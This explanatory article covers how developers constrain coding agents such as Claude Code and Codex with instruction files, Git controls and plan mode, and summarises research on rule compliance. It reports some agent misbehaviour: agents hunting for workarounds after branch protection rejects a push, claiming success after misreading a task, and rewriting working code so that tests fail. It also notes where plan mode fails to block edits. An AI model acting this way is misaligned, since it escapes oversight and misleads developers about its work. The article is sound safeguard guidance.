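# Constraining coding agents through instructions on change size, branches and credentials

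## What a coding agent can do to a repository, and where its instructions come from

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it judges a programming task done. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Developers describe the task in ordinary language, and many also write standing rules the same way, such as planning before a large task, keeping changes small, staying off the main branch, leaving credentials alone and asking before deleting anything. These rules usually go in an instruction file, a text file in the project's repository with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. At the start of a session, the tool loads this file into the model's context, the text the model works from. Whether such a rule protects anything depends on what the agent could do without it and on how the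 rule reaches the agent.

### The loop, and one bug fix

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the harness, supplies its tools. At each turn the model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as opening a file, replacing some lines or running a command. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to produce its next response. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more information. An agent that has misread the task can therefore stop and report success.

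Suppose an online shop takes ten per cent off orders of 100 euros or more, and a test for an order of exactly 100 euros fails. The developer types "fix the failing test". The agent asks to run the test suite, and the harness returns the output, which includes the test's name and the expected and actual totals. The agent searches for the pricing function, opens the file and finds a "greater than" sign where the shop needs "greater than or equal to". It requests an edit to that line and runs the tests again. They pass, and it reports back. Anthropic lists nearly the same six steps as typical for such a request. The diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes, contains one removed line and one added line.

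Nothing in the loop confined the agent to that line. It could have changed the expected total in the test, or rewritten the pricing module and reformatted forty other files. Claude Code has access to the project's files and a terminal, where, according to Anthropic, it can run any command the user could, including Git, package managers and scripts. If the developer has logged in to a cloud provider from that terminal, the agent's commands will usually use the same login.

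When the model requests a command, the harness can run it immediately, prompt the user first, or refuse it. An instruction file acts earlier, by influencing what the model requests.

### The parts of Git that matter here

Most software projects record their history with Git, a version-control program. Both damage to a repository and repairs to it usually happen through Git. The agent edits the working files, which are ordinary files on disk. A commit is a saved snapshot of the project with a message and a pointer to the previous snapshot. A branch is a named line of commits. Anyone can start a new branch in a second and work on it without disturbing the others.

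All of this happens on one machine until somebody pushes. A push copies commits to the remote copy of the repository, on a server such as GitHub's, and colleagues fetch them from there. The remote's main branch is the shared line of history from which the team builds or releases the project. A pull request is a proposal to merge another branch into the main branch, open to review before the merge.

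In the shop example, a careful agent would create a branch for the discount fix, commit the one-line change, push the branch and open a pull request. A colleague would then read the diff and merge it. A mistake can affect more people as the change moves through these steps. After an edit or a commit it is still on one disk, after a push it reaches everyone with access to the remote, and after a merge it reaches everyone who builds or uses the product.

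### Four kinds of damage

An unreviewable change is the easiest to undo while it is still in a pull request, because the reviewer can decline it and the main branch stays as it was. But nobody can read two thousand lines properly, and if someone approves the change anyway, a fault can enter the main branch unnoticed. By the time the fault shows, later commits may depend on the same code, so reversing the merge means reworking them too.

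A broken main branch blocks everyone who builds from it. A new commit that reverses the bad one usually fixes it, and this takes minutes once somebody has found the cause. By then, a team that deploys automatically from main may already have served the broken version to customers. A force push is worse because it replaces the history of the remote branch instead of adding to it. The overwritten commits may survive in a colleague's copy or, for a limited time, in Git's local logs, but somebody has to notice they are missing and look for them.

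Leaking a credential (a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system) cannot be undone. If an agent commits and pushes a file containing a database password, deleting the line in a second commit leaves the password in the first, where anyone who can fetch the history can find it. Rewriting the history does not remove the password from copies that other people have already made. The owner has to revoke the credential and issue a new one, which ends the exposure but does not reverse anything already done with the password. An agent can also misuse a credential that has not leaked. If it finds an administrator's key in a configuration file and uses it for a small task, it could damage anything the key gives access to.

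Lost data may be easy to restore or gone permanently. Git can restore any file as it stood at a commit, but it does not hold uncommitted edits or the files on the project's ignore list, which often include local databases and settings. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, and the user can rewind to that snapshot. Anthropic notes that rewinding does not reverse what a shell command did to a file, unless the agent had already changed that file with its editing tools in the same conversation. If the agent uses a shell command to delete a file it has never edited, rewinding won't restore it. The snapshots also exclude changes to databases, external services and deployments. A dropped database table can be restored only from a backup, without whatever users wrote after the backup ran.

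The differences affect how reliably an agent must follow a written rule. Occasional violations may be acceptable when the rule limits the size of a diff, but they are not acceptable when it protects a production database.

### The texts that reach the model

The developer's request is one of several texts in the model's context. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists Claude Code's instruction files from the broadest scope to the narrowest, which is also the order in which the model receives them. The table adds the other sources.

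| Source | Who writes it | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The vendor | First, ahead of the instruction files |
| Managed CLAUDE.md | The organisation, for all users of a machine | At launch, before the other instruction files |
| User CLAUDE.md | The developer, for all projects | At launch, after the managed file |
| Project CLAUDE.md | The team, through version control | At launch, after the user file |
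| CLAUDE.local.md | The developer, for one project, uncommitted | Directly after the project file beside it |
| Auto memory | The model itself, from earlier corrections | At launch, up to 200 lines or 25 KB of its index |
| Built-in reminders | The vendor | During the session |
| Current request | The developer | As a message in the conversation |

A coding agent's instructions all reach the model as text. Anthropic explains that the contents of CLAUDE.md arrive as a user message after the system prompt, and that Claude Code concatenates the files rather than letting one override another. If the user's file and the project's file conflict, the model receives both instructions. Source code and command output go into the same context.

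When instructions conflict, the outcome therefore depends partly on how the model tends to behave, and the vendors describe this differently. In September 2026 the documentation for Claude Code still gave a project's rules higher priority than a user's personal rules because they load later. By late November Anthropic had withdrawn that claim and said instead that neither set overrides the other and the model may follow either one. It also warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions in general. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, in its version of May 2026, is more definite about Codex. Codex joins the files from the project's root down to the current directory, and the files nearest the current directory override earlier guidance "because they appear later in the combined prompt". But both products rely on the position of instructions in a text,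 so it seems safer to read OpenAI's "override" as a strong tendency than as a guarantee. The exception is a file named AGENTS.override.md, because Codex takes at most one instruction file per directory and looks for that name first, so an ordinary AGENTS.md in the same directory never reaches the model.

How the user's current request ranks against the instruction files is less well documented than how the files rank against each other. According to a page on the AGENTS.md format hosted by Mintlify, a secondary source, the user's chat message always overrides the file, and the file closest to the edited code overrides those further away. Most developers would expect an agent to behave this way, but it also means that a user who hurriedly types "just push it" can override a rule the team agreed on months before.

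The vendor's built-in instructions can also conflict with a project's rules. Claude Code adds instructions about commits and pull requests during a session, including a line that credits the model as co-author. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a census of popular repositories, Zarzycki (2026) found that 7.5% of the repositories with rules on commit messages prohibit crediting an AI there. Anthropic advises anyone whose CLAUDE.md covers commits or pull requests to turn off the built-in instructions.

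Sometimes a rule loses because it never arrives. Several of the ways this can happen are easy to miss:

- Claude Code has been able to read AGENTS.md directly since version 2.1.277, but by default only where no CLAUDE.md exists in the working directory or above it. A CLAUDE.local.md counts for this purpose. A developer who adds one for private notes thereby stops the tool from loading the team's AGENTS.md, as Anthropic points out.
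- Codex stops its search at the directory where the user started it. Rules in a payments subfolder do not load at the start of a session that begins at the root. It also stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default, and since it works downwards the most specific files are the ones at risk.
- In a long session Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, and a rule that the developer gave only in the chat may disappear with the detail. The tool reads the CLAUDE.md at the project's root again from disk afterwards.
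- An organisation's managed CLAUDE.md resists the setting that excludes individual files. It still does not load if a developer starts the session with CLAUDE.md loading turned off altogether.

Projects that serve several agents may also keep several instruction files, which can give conflicting guidance. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) lists AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and GitHub's own formats as supported files. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections from different files in the same repositories and judged that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. For example, the AGENTS.md of Dawarich, a location-tracking application, prescribes one formatting tool for JavaScript and its CLAUDE.md prescribes another. Most projects avoid this by making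 one file point to the other, but Zarzycki found that 598 of the 2,388 repositories with both files in the census keep separate content in each.

Contradictions can also build up inside a single file. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Agent READMEs* that developers mostly add to such files. Of 100 commits they examined, 66 added instructions, while deletions appeared only 19 times. So an old rule is likely to stay beside the newer one meant to replace it.

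### A rule and an enforced control

Anthropic's sample text for organisation-wide instructions includes the sentence "Never push directly to main." This rule usually makes the model less likely to request such a push, but it doesn't block the command if the model requests it anyway. The corresponding enforced control is branch protection, a setting on the hosting server that rejects direct pushes to the main branch whether or not the agent has read the rule.

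Anthropic makes the same distinction in Claude Code. It calls CLAUDE.md "context, not enforced configuration" and directs organisations to settings for anything that must hold regardless of what the model decides. Claude Code's controls include deny rules, hooks and sandboxes. Precedence also works differently for settings than for instructions, because software resolves it. Settings that an organisation manages override every other settings file, with some exceptions that Anthropic lists.

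A written rule about branches is still useful when the server enforces branch protection, because it gives the agent a reason to open a pull request from the start. Without it, an agent that runs into branch protection gets an error message and may spend its next few turns looking for a workaround. Much of what developers want, such as a sensible plan or a diff that a colleague can follow, is also hard to express as a server setting. How often agents obey written rules has to be measured, and the rates vary with the rule and its wording.

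### How common written rules are

On 16 October 2026, Zarzycki searched GitHub for public repositories with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), a push in the previous 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of the 22,854 repositories returned, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top directory. The share was 23.2% among repositories with fewer than 5,000 stars and 59.6% among the 89 with 100,000 or more. The median instruction set, counting both files together where a repository had both, was 818 words long, and a tenth of the sets were longer than 3,000 words.

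The adoption figure depends heavily on which repositories are sampled. Shanto and colleagues drew 1,000 repositories from a dataset of projects that had received pull requests from coding agents, and found instruction files in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. The census did not select for agent use, so its 26.3% describes popular open-source projects in general. It does not measure how many of those projects use agents, and it excludes private company code.

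To study the files' contents, Zarzycki used Anthropic's models to split them into 341,852 statements and label each one. The main percentages come from 992 repositories, weighted to represent the whole set. Nearly every instruction set contains directives, which range from strict obligations to permissions. The most common form is a plain imperative without "must" or "never". Although 77.8% of instruction sets prohibit something, prohibitions make up on average only 15.8% of a repository's directives. Rules on version control or collaboration, which would include those about branches and pull requests, appear in 58.0% of instruction sets. Most directives (74.0%) come without a reason, and only 10.8% of repositories include an incident or other evidence to support any of their rules.

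Developers do not always write these instructions themselves. About a third of the instruction sets show signs of a generator or tool, share wording with other projects, or have a first commit marked as an AI's work. The development server of the web framework Next.js inserts its own block of instructions into the file. Zarzycki cautions that such evidence does not establish who wrote which sentence. Still, anyone judging a project's rules cannot assume that someone deliberately chose each one.

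The share of repositories with a file and the median length are simple counts, but the other figures are less reliable because they depend on labels that models assigned. The only human check was by Zarzycki himself, who coded 60 statements before seeing the models' answers. Excluding mere references such as command lists, he agreed with the models on whether a statement was a description or a rule in 82–83% of cases. On the broad subject area, agreement fell to between 43% and 50%. The models agreed with each other far more than with him, but they all came from one company, so this is weak evidence that their labels are right. The 58.0% for version control and collaboration depends on these subject labels, so it is a rough estimate despite its narrow error margin of 54.3% to 61.7%.

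In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. Two people labeled a sample of 332 files by topic, and a third settled disagreements. Testing was the most common topic, appearing in 75.9% of the labeled files. Development process, which includes the use of Git, appeared in 65.1%, and security in only 14.8%. The researchers concluded that developers use the files to make agents functional but provide few guardrails.

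Zarzycki applied the same categories to his newer collection and estimated that 28% of files cover security, after correcting for the model's tendency to assign too many labels. The comparable figure for the earlier study, counting only its AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, is 17%. The two samples differ in date and kind of project, so the gap does not prove that developers have become more careful. Neither percentage is the share of projects with a rule about credentials, because the category covers the security of the software as well as the conduct of the agent. A file with detailed instructions on validating user input counts under security even if it doesn't mention what the agent may do with a token it finds.

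## Writing rules the agent will follow

The instruction "Be careful with Git" is too vague to guide a coding agent. If an agent committed straight to the main branch with a tidy message, a colleague reading the history afterwards could not say whether it had broken the rule.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) sorted instructions from real projects by three criteria that can also be used to test draft rules. A rule is explicit if the file states it directly rather than leaving the reader to infer it from an example. It is actionable if it describes a concrete behaviour that an agent can carry out while changing software. It is observable if someone can check compliance from the files or the commit, without guessing at the agent's reasoning.

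"Be careful with Git" is explicit at best. It names no action, so there is nothing to check. A usable version is longer:

> Before the first edit, create a branch whose name starts with `agent/` and commit only to that branch. Do not commit or push to `main` unless the current request names `main`. When the tests pass, push the branch and open a pull request. If the server rejects a push, stop and report the error.

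Anyone with access to the repository can check the branch name, the commits on the main branch and the pull request. You need a record of the session only to check the last sentence, because an agent that stopped and one that spent ten turns on a workaround may leave the same history in the repository.

The rewritten rule also follows a template from *AgentGuard* (2026), which describes how to derive rules from records of agent runs that went wrong. The template has five fields: when the rule applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, what to do instead, and the stage of work the rule applies to. The alternative should be the smallest one that avoids the bad outcome and still serves the task. It is easy to leave out, but the agent needs an alternative because it still has to finish the task.

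The "when" field also matters for measurement. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following in coding agents, uses rules narrow enough to judge as pass, fail or not applicable from the evidence of a run. If a task ends without a commit, it has not tested a rule about where to commit. Counting it as a success inflates the compliance rate, which is the share of applicable cases in which the agent followed the rule.

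### How often agents followed rules from real projects

Voria and colleagues combined a collection of instruction files with a dataset of commits by coding agents on GitHub. They treated each distinct version of a file as a snapshot and linked it to the commits that agents made while it was current. This gave them 621 snapshots and 6,541 commits from 268 repositories. The agents were Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot.

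A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the snapshots. It labeled 10,324 as explicit, 8,726 of those as also actionable, and 6,552 of those as also observable. The last number is probably too high. One of the researchers rechecked 84 snapshots by hand and agreed with the model about observability in 85.0% of cases. Most of the model's errors were labeling instructions observable when they weren't. In the rechecked sample, 27.7% of the instructions met all three criteria, compared with 44.0% in the whole collection.

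For each of the 6,552 rules, the researchers then had a second model write ten candidate scripts to check compliance and ten pairs of invented commits. In each pair, one commit obeyed the rule and the other broke it. The researchers accepted a script only if it classified at least two of the pairs correctly and its results largely matched those of another script. This produced an accepted script for 4,123 of the rules.

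The researchers ran each script only on commits that touched a matching type of file, since a rule about naming Python methods doesn't apply to a commit that changes only a YAML configuration file. Half of these rules had no matching commit. That left 2,053 rules, or 13.8% of the original candidates, and 18,594 rule-commit pairs.

The mean compliance rate across these rules was 59.8%, but few rules were near the mean. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in only some. The table gives the figures for the categories most relevant here.

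| Category of rule | Rules checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and Run | 62 | 69.9% | 100.0% |
| Implementation Details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100.0% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100.0% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0.0% |
| Development Process | 50 | 34.0% | 0.0% |

Development Process, the category that includes conventions on branches and commit messages, had a significantly lower rate in the full sample than Build and Run, Documentation and Implementation Details. This suggests that agents may follow rules about Git less often. When the researchers kept only rules with at least three applicable commits, 14 Development Process rules remained and their mean fell to 25.0%. None of the three differences survived the correction for multiple comparisons. With a minimum of five commits,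 7 rules remained and the mean fell to 21.4%. These lower means are consistent with the gap, but there are too few rules to establish it.

The Security figure is weaker still. Of 99 observable security rules, 48 had an accepted script and 18 had a commit to which they applied. A mean over 18 rules gives little idea of how agents treat security rules in general, and even less of how they treat rules on credentials.

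Copilot's commits complied more often (66.0%) than those of Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%), and the gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained under the stricter check. The comparison does not control for the kinds of rules each agent received, so it can't show that Copilot is better at following rules.

### How far to trust these figures

Some of the always-or-never pattern may come from how few commits each rule applied to. The median rule had only three applicable commits, and 540 rules had exactly one, so those could only score 0% or 100%. Voria and colleagues tested this by keeping only rules with at least five applicable commits, and 86.2% of those rules were still at one extreme or the other.

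Faulty scripts are harder to rule out. One researcher read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) correctly checked the intended behaviour. The most common fault was treating an example from the instruction file as a requirement. If a naming rule gave a particular filename as an illustration, the script might look only for that filename. It would then fail almost every commit and put the rule in the "never" group. Scripts could also overstate compliance, since 62.3% of the accepted ones reported it for a commit with no relevant files. The file-type filter should exclude most such commits, but any that remain count as compliance. Requiring a minimum number of commits fixes neither problem, because a faulty script repeats its mistake on every commit.

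The scripts also checked whole files instead of only the lines the agent had changed, so an agent could be blamed for a violation that was already there. It is safer to read 59.8% as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Voria and colleagues call their non-compliance rate a floor because permissive scripts can only make agents look more compliant, but overly strict scripts have the opposite effect, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot quantify the balance.

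The figure also does not measure what the rules achieved. An agent that writes Java will probably name its methods in the usual style whether or not a rule requires it, and the study has no comparison runs without the rule.

For anyone worried about damage, a bigger limitation is that commits don't show whether the agent followed many important rules. If an agent told to "ask before deleting anything" deletes a file, the commit shows the deletion but not whether the agent asked first. If it drops a database table, the commit may show nothing. A commit also doesn't show whether the agent ran the linter before committing, as Voria and colleagues point out, or whether it opened a file of passwords it was told not to open. Testing these rules requires a log of the agent's commands and messages, which experiments on harmful actions can provide.

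Voria and colleagues advise developers to prefer rules that someone can check from the files an agent changes. This advice makes sense for coding conventions. A team that needs confirmation before deletions should keep that rule anyway and check the session logs to see whether the agent followed it.

### Where the rule stands in the file

Voria and colleagues also recommend one behaviour per rule, commands instead of descriptions, and no qualifiers such as "when appropriate". Their data can't confirm that this raises compliance, because they only checked rules that had already been judged explicit and actionable. A test would have to vary how the rules are written while keeping the task the same.

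In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested how the structure of an instruction file affects whether an agent follows it. He ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. The rule required the agent to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. In sessions without an instruction file, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions. With a 250-line file that had the rule near the top, it added the comment to 67.7% of functions. The file clearly caused the behaviour, but the agent still missed about a third of the functions, even though the rule is very easy to understand.

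McMillan then changed the file in four ways:

| Feature varied | Range | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 to 500 lines | 60.0% to 67.7% |
| Position of the rule | Top to bottom of a 250-line file | 61.8% to 67.7% |
| Number of files | One to four | 61.7% to 68.2% |
| Contradictory instruction in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7% or 64.1% |

None of the differences was statistically detectable. A further analysis gave positive evidence that length and contradiction had little or no effect. For position and the number of files, the data only rule out differences larger than about six percentage points. So a developer with a file of ordinary length probably gains little by moving a rule from the middle to the top.

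McMillan tested only one phrasing of the rule and nothing longer than 500 lines. His contradictory instruction was to keep non-documentation comments out of function bodies. It didn't mention the marker, and a direct ban on `// @tracked` might have had more effect.

The task made a larger difference than the layout. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance falls to about 69% after ten more functions. The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data, so it needs an independent test. In 65.7% of the sessions with an instruction file, the agent failed to comply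 in at least one function, typically by the fourth, but it often complied again later.

The two studies count differently, which may explain why this partial obedience doesn't match the always-or-never pattern in the commits. McMillan scored each function separately, while a script that checks a whole commit may report a violation if one function in sixteen breaks the rule. Agents may therefore mostly follow some of the rules in the "never" group.

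### What difference the wording makes

*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) offers a clearer comparison of ways to express a rule. It tested agents on extending projects whose six existing endpoints, the addresses through which other programs use the software, all followed one convention, when the new code was supposed to follow another. Without guidance, none of 60 runs adopted the new convention. With only a code example, 38 of 60 did. With a written rule that named the new convention and gave it priority over the existing code, 59 of 60 did, and adding the example to the rule brought no measurable improvement. In a separate test, all 60 runs succeeded with the rule in the task description, and so did all 60 with the rule in the instruction file.

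The written rule included both the convention and its priority over what the agent would find in the project. The priority matters because a coding agent reads a lot of existing code before it writes any. If forty old modules break a new rule, the agent sees each one as an example against it. A developer who introduces a convention should therefore write that it applies even where older code differs.

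Naming the exact command also seems to help. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, recorded which tools agents used on real programming tasks. Agents ran `uv`, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the averages were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Part of the difference may arise because developers mention the tools their projects use. Still, an agent told to "install dependencies with `uv`" doesn't have to work out which tool "use our usual tooling" refers to.

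A concrete fact can work in the same way. One project in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) had a warning in its instruction file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the warning, 2.44 times with the whole file in its context, and 1.67 times when it could look up the same text on demand. Khatri found this after the fact, on a handful of tasks, and treats it as exploratory. The warning is still a useful model for a rule because it includes the reason for running a narrower test.

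Sources agree less on whether to phrase rules as "do" or "do not". *Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends positive rules with a stated reason, but bases this on research into human compliance and other work in AI, not on tests with coding agents. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of one developer's rules, cites an experiment that points the other way: only prohibitions helped on their own, and randomly chosen rules helped as much as curated ones. If the result holds, some of the benefit comes from a general change in how the agent works rather than from the content of the rules, and better results after adding a rule do not prove that the rule was well chosen. The case study's account of the experiment is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the experiments described above.

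A sensible rule can include both a prohibition and the action to take instead, as in "Do not edit files in `generated/`; change the template and run `make generate`". The prohibition makes violations easy to recognise, and the alternative lets the agent finish its task.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports that one team's agents followed precise rules more reliably than general guidance. The team wrote the precise rules later, so other changes over the same period could explain the improvement.

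### Rules that have gone out of date

A precise rule can become wrong when the project changes. An instruction to "run the relevant tests" will survive a reorganisation of the project, but one that gives the path to the tests may not. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports possibly outdated code references in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories.

Agents tend to follow such instructions even when the existing code contradicts them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while every module used a logging library. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project, and a script classified their choices. The agents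 followed the outdated file in 90.1% of the choices and the code in 4.2%.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs, but still followed the file in most of its choices. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those. So an outdated style rule can cause an agent to break working software.

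Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two kinds of text reach the model. The instruction file arrives as an instruction, whereas code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower. This training protects the agent against commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page or a file, but it also gives an outdated line in the instruction file priority over the code that the line once described.

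The remedy was one sentence in the user's own instruction file directing the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagrees with the documentation, and to list each disagreement in its final reply. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting old code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs with the sentence.

In these projects the file was always the outdated source, while in *Precedent or Intent?* the experimenters wanted the agent to depart from the code. Both groups got what they wanted by stating which source has priority. A blanket instruction to favour existing code is therefore risky for a team in the middle of a migration, because the agent would probably keep copying the old convention. The agent might also copy practices that break a security rule, such as keeping passwords in plain text, if it finds them in several modules.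 Xu and Wu did not test such cases.

Some instructions are rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", and the state of the code can't make them false. Others describe the code, such as "We use print for progress messages", and an agent can check them against it. A team could state that existing code overrides only the descriptions, and that prohibitions apply whatever the code does. It could also delete many of the descriptions, since the agent can read the code.

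Deleting a doubtful instruction may do very little harm. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* includes an example from pyflow, a code analysis program whose instruction file listed an outdated test command. The agent needed one call to verify its bug fix when the command was corrected, and two when the instruction was removed. This is a single example, but one extra call seems better than having to maintain the instruction.

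Developers seldom delete instructions, though. In one set of 441 company repositories that Xu and Wu cite, developers had never changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files after first committing them. McMillan's results suggest that extra length alone does little harm to compliance with one simple rule, at least up to 500 lines, so the better reason to prune is that any remaining line can become false.

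### Task success, time and cost

A developer may also expect instruction files to make agents better at programming, but three studies seem to disagree about whether they do. Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs and no significant gain in task success. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that agents worked faster, and Khatri found almost no difference.

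| Study | Agents | Tasks | Task success | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | 438, from two benchmarks | No significant change | Cost up by 20% to 23% with generated files, and by at most 19% with developers' own |
| Lulla and colleagues | Codex | 124 small pull requests | Outside the study | Median time down 28.6%, median output tokens down 16.6% |
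| Khatri | Claude Code, Codex | 17 from three repositories | No measurable change | Mostly unchanged |

Most of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes, and an agent can finish sooner without solving more tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues ran hidden tests to see whether the agent had solved the task. Files generated by a model lowered success by 0.5% on one benchmark and 2% on the other, while files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%. All of these changes were small enough to be chance. Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. They inspected 50 results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they did not test whether the code was correct.

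Counting only output tokens would overstate the savings from an instruction file. In Lulla and colleagues' study, the agent wrote less text with an instruction file, but the median total number of tokens, mostly text the agent reads, stayed about the same (it rose by 1.3%).

Different outcomes do not fully explain the disagreement between the studies. Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex, with a closely related model, and the average cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54 with the developers' files. The error margins are wide, and the tasks differed. Lulla and colleagues used only pull requests of at most 100 changed lines, and they selected instruction files that described the project's structure and conventions. The choice of agent can't fully explain the disagreement either. Khatri suggests that the earlier studies may disagree because one used Codex and the other Claude, but Gloaguen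 and colleagues tested both, along with Qwen Code.

Records of the runs show that the extra money went to following the instruction files. Agents with a file ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the project's own tools, all of which costs money whether or not it changes the result. Overviews of the repository, which many instruction files include, did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the instruction file to requirements that an agent could not learn from the existing documentation.

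Khatri examined tasks the agent had narrowly failed and found that it usually had the information it needed. In one case it built the whole optimisation but introduced a bug. No instruction file would have supplied the missing skill. But with only 17 tasks, his experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference as large as 30 percentage points, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from instruction files.

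Averages can also hide a bad result for one agent. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an instruction file lowered Codex's score on hidden tests by a third, while the scores of three other agents moved by less than 2.5 points. A team that changes agents should therefore test its file again.

None of these success metrics measures whether the agent stays off the main branch or leaves a password alone, so they don't show whether a file prevents accidents. A file that leaves the success rate unchanged and adds a fifth to the cost could still be worth having if it prevents one serious accident.

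### Five rules at once

An agent can have a high compliance rate for each rule and still often break at least one. Suppose a file contains five rules and the agent obeys each of them on 95% of tasks. If the failures are independent, it will obey all five on about 77% of tasks (0.95⁵). With ten such rules, the figure falls to about 60%.

The always-or-never pattern makes the assumption of independence doubtful. In the extreme case, a 95% average could mean that agents always follow 95 of every 100 rules and never follow the other five. A file with five rules from that collection would still have about a 77% chance of containing no ignored rule. But the agent would either obey the whole file on every task or break the same rules on every task, so running a task again would not help.

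An agent that obeys each of five rules on 95% of tasks may obey all five on anywhere from 75% to 95% of tasks, depending on how often it breaks several rules on the same task. The share is 95% if the agent breaks rules only in sessions where the instruction file did not load, and breaks all five in those sessions. It is 75% if no two failures fall on the same task.

This is a reason to record results for each rule separately. If an agent breaks a rule on each of the first four tasks where it applies, the rule probably needs new wording or an enforced control. Four successes are much weaker evidence that a rule works, because an agent that obeys it only 80% of the time still has about a 41% chance of passing four tasks in a row.

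## Planning a large task before files change

The rule "plan before a large task" leaves the agent to decide what counts as large and what counts as a plan. A version that someone can check defines both:

> If a task will change more than three files, or you cannot yet name the files, read the relevant code first. Then propose a plan that states the goal, what is out of scope, and the risks. List the steps in order, with the files each step will change and how you will check the result. Wait for approval before editing any files.

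The agent reads first because otherwise it has to guess how the code works. The file lists and the out-of-scope line let a reviewer recognise work that nobody asked for. The checks let both the agent and the reviewer tell whether a step is finished.

The limit of three files is only an example, and a file count alone is a crude test. Renaming a function may touch forty files and still be mechanical, while changing one line in the code that stores passwords could lock out every user. Anthropic recommends planning when the developer is unsure of the approach or doesn't know the code, as well as when a change covers several files. It suggests skipping the plan if the developer could describe the diff in one sentence, as with the one-line discount fix. xAI's *Plan Mode* also advises against plans for renames, formatting and obvious bug fixes, and recommends them for unclear requirements and high-impact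 restructuring. A team could therefore add "or if the change affects stored data" to the rule.

### What plan mode blocks

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent may read files and propose a plan but is not meant to change files until the user approves it. Tools differ in how much of this they enforce. The table draws on documentation from Anthropic and xAI, OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, and *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* by Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), which covers Google's terminal agent.

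| Tool | What the software blocks during planning | What can still change files |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Changes to any file except the agent's own plans | Nothing by default, according to Google |
| Claude Code | Edits to source files, in most sessions | Shell commands that pass a prompt or a review by a second model |
| Grok Build | Edit tools, except on the session's plan file | Shell commands, and helper agents that the main agent starts |
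| Codex | Changes, once the user selects read-only permissions | The agent, if the user types `/plan` without that setting |

OpenAI describes Codex's `/plan` command as a way to get a proposal before implementation starts, but doesn't say in that description that the command blocks edits. For planning without changes, OpenAI directs users to the read-only setting, so anyone who needs a guarantee should also turn it on.

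In Claude Code, plan mode stops blocking edits in a terminal session where the "bypass permissions" mode is available, and shell commands run with almost no checks. This is easy to trigger by accident because one startup flag makes that mode available without switching it on. A developer who starts every session with this flag may therefore believe that plan mode is blocking edits, when the files are protected only as long as the model follows its instructions.

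Claude Code and Grok Build allow edits once the user approves the plan, but Codex stays read-only until the user changes that setting. In Claude Code, the first option in the approval prompt normally also switches the session to auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. After approval, the plan is just more text in the agent's context. Unless the team adds other controls, it depends on the model whether the agent actually read the files, stays within the scope and stops when it should.

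### Replacing a login library used in 40 files

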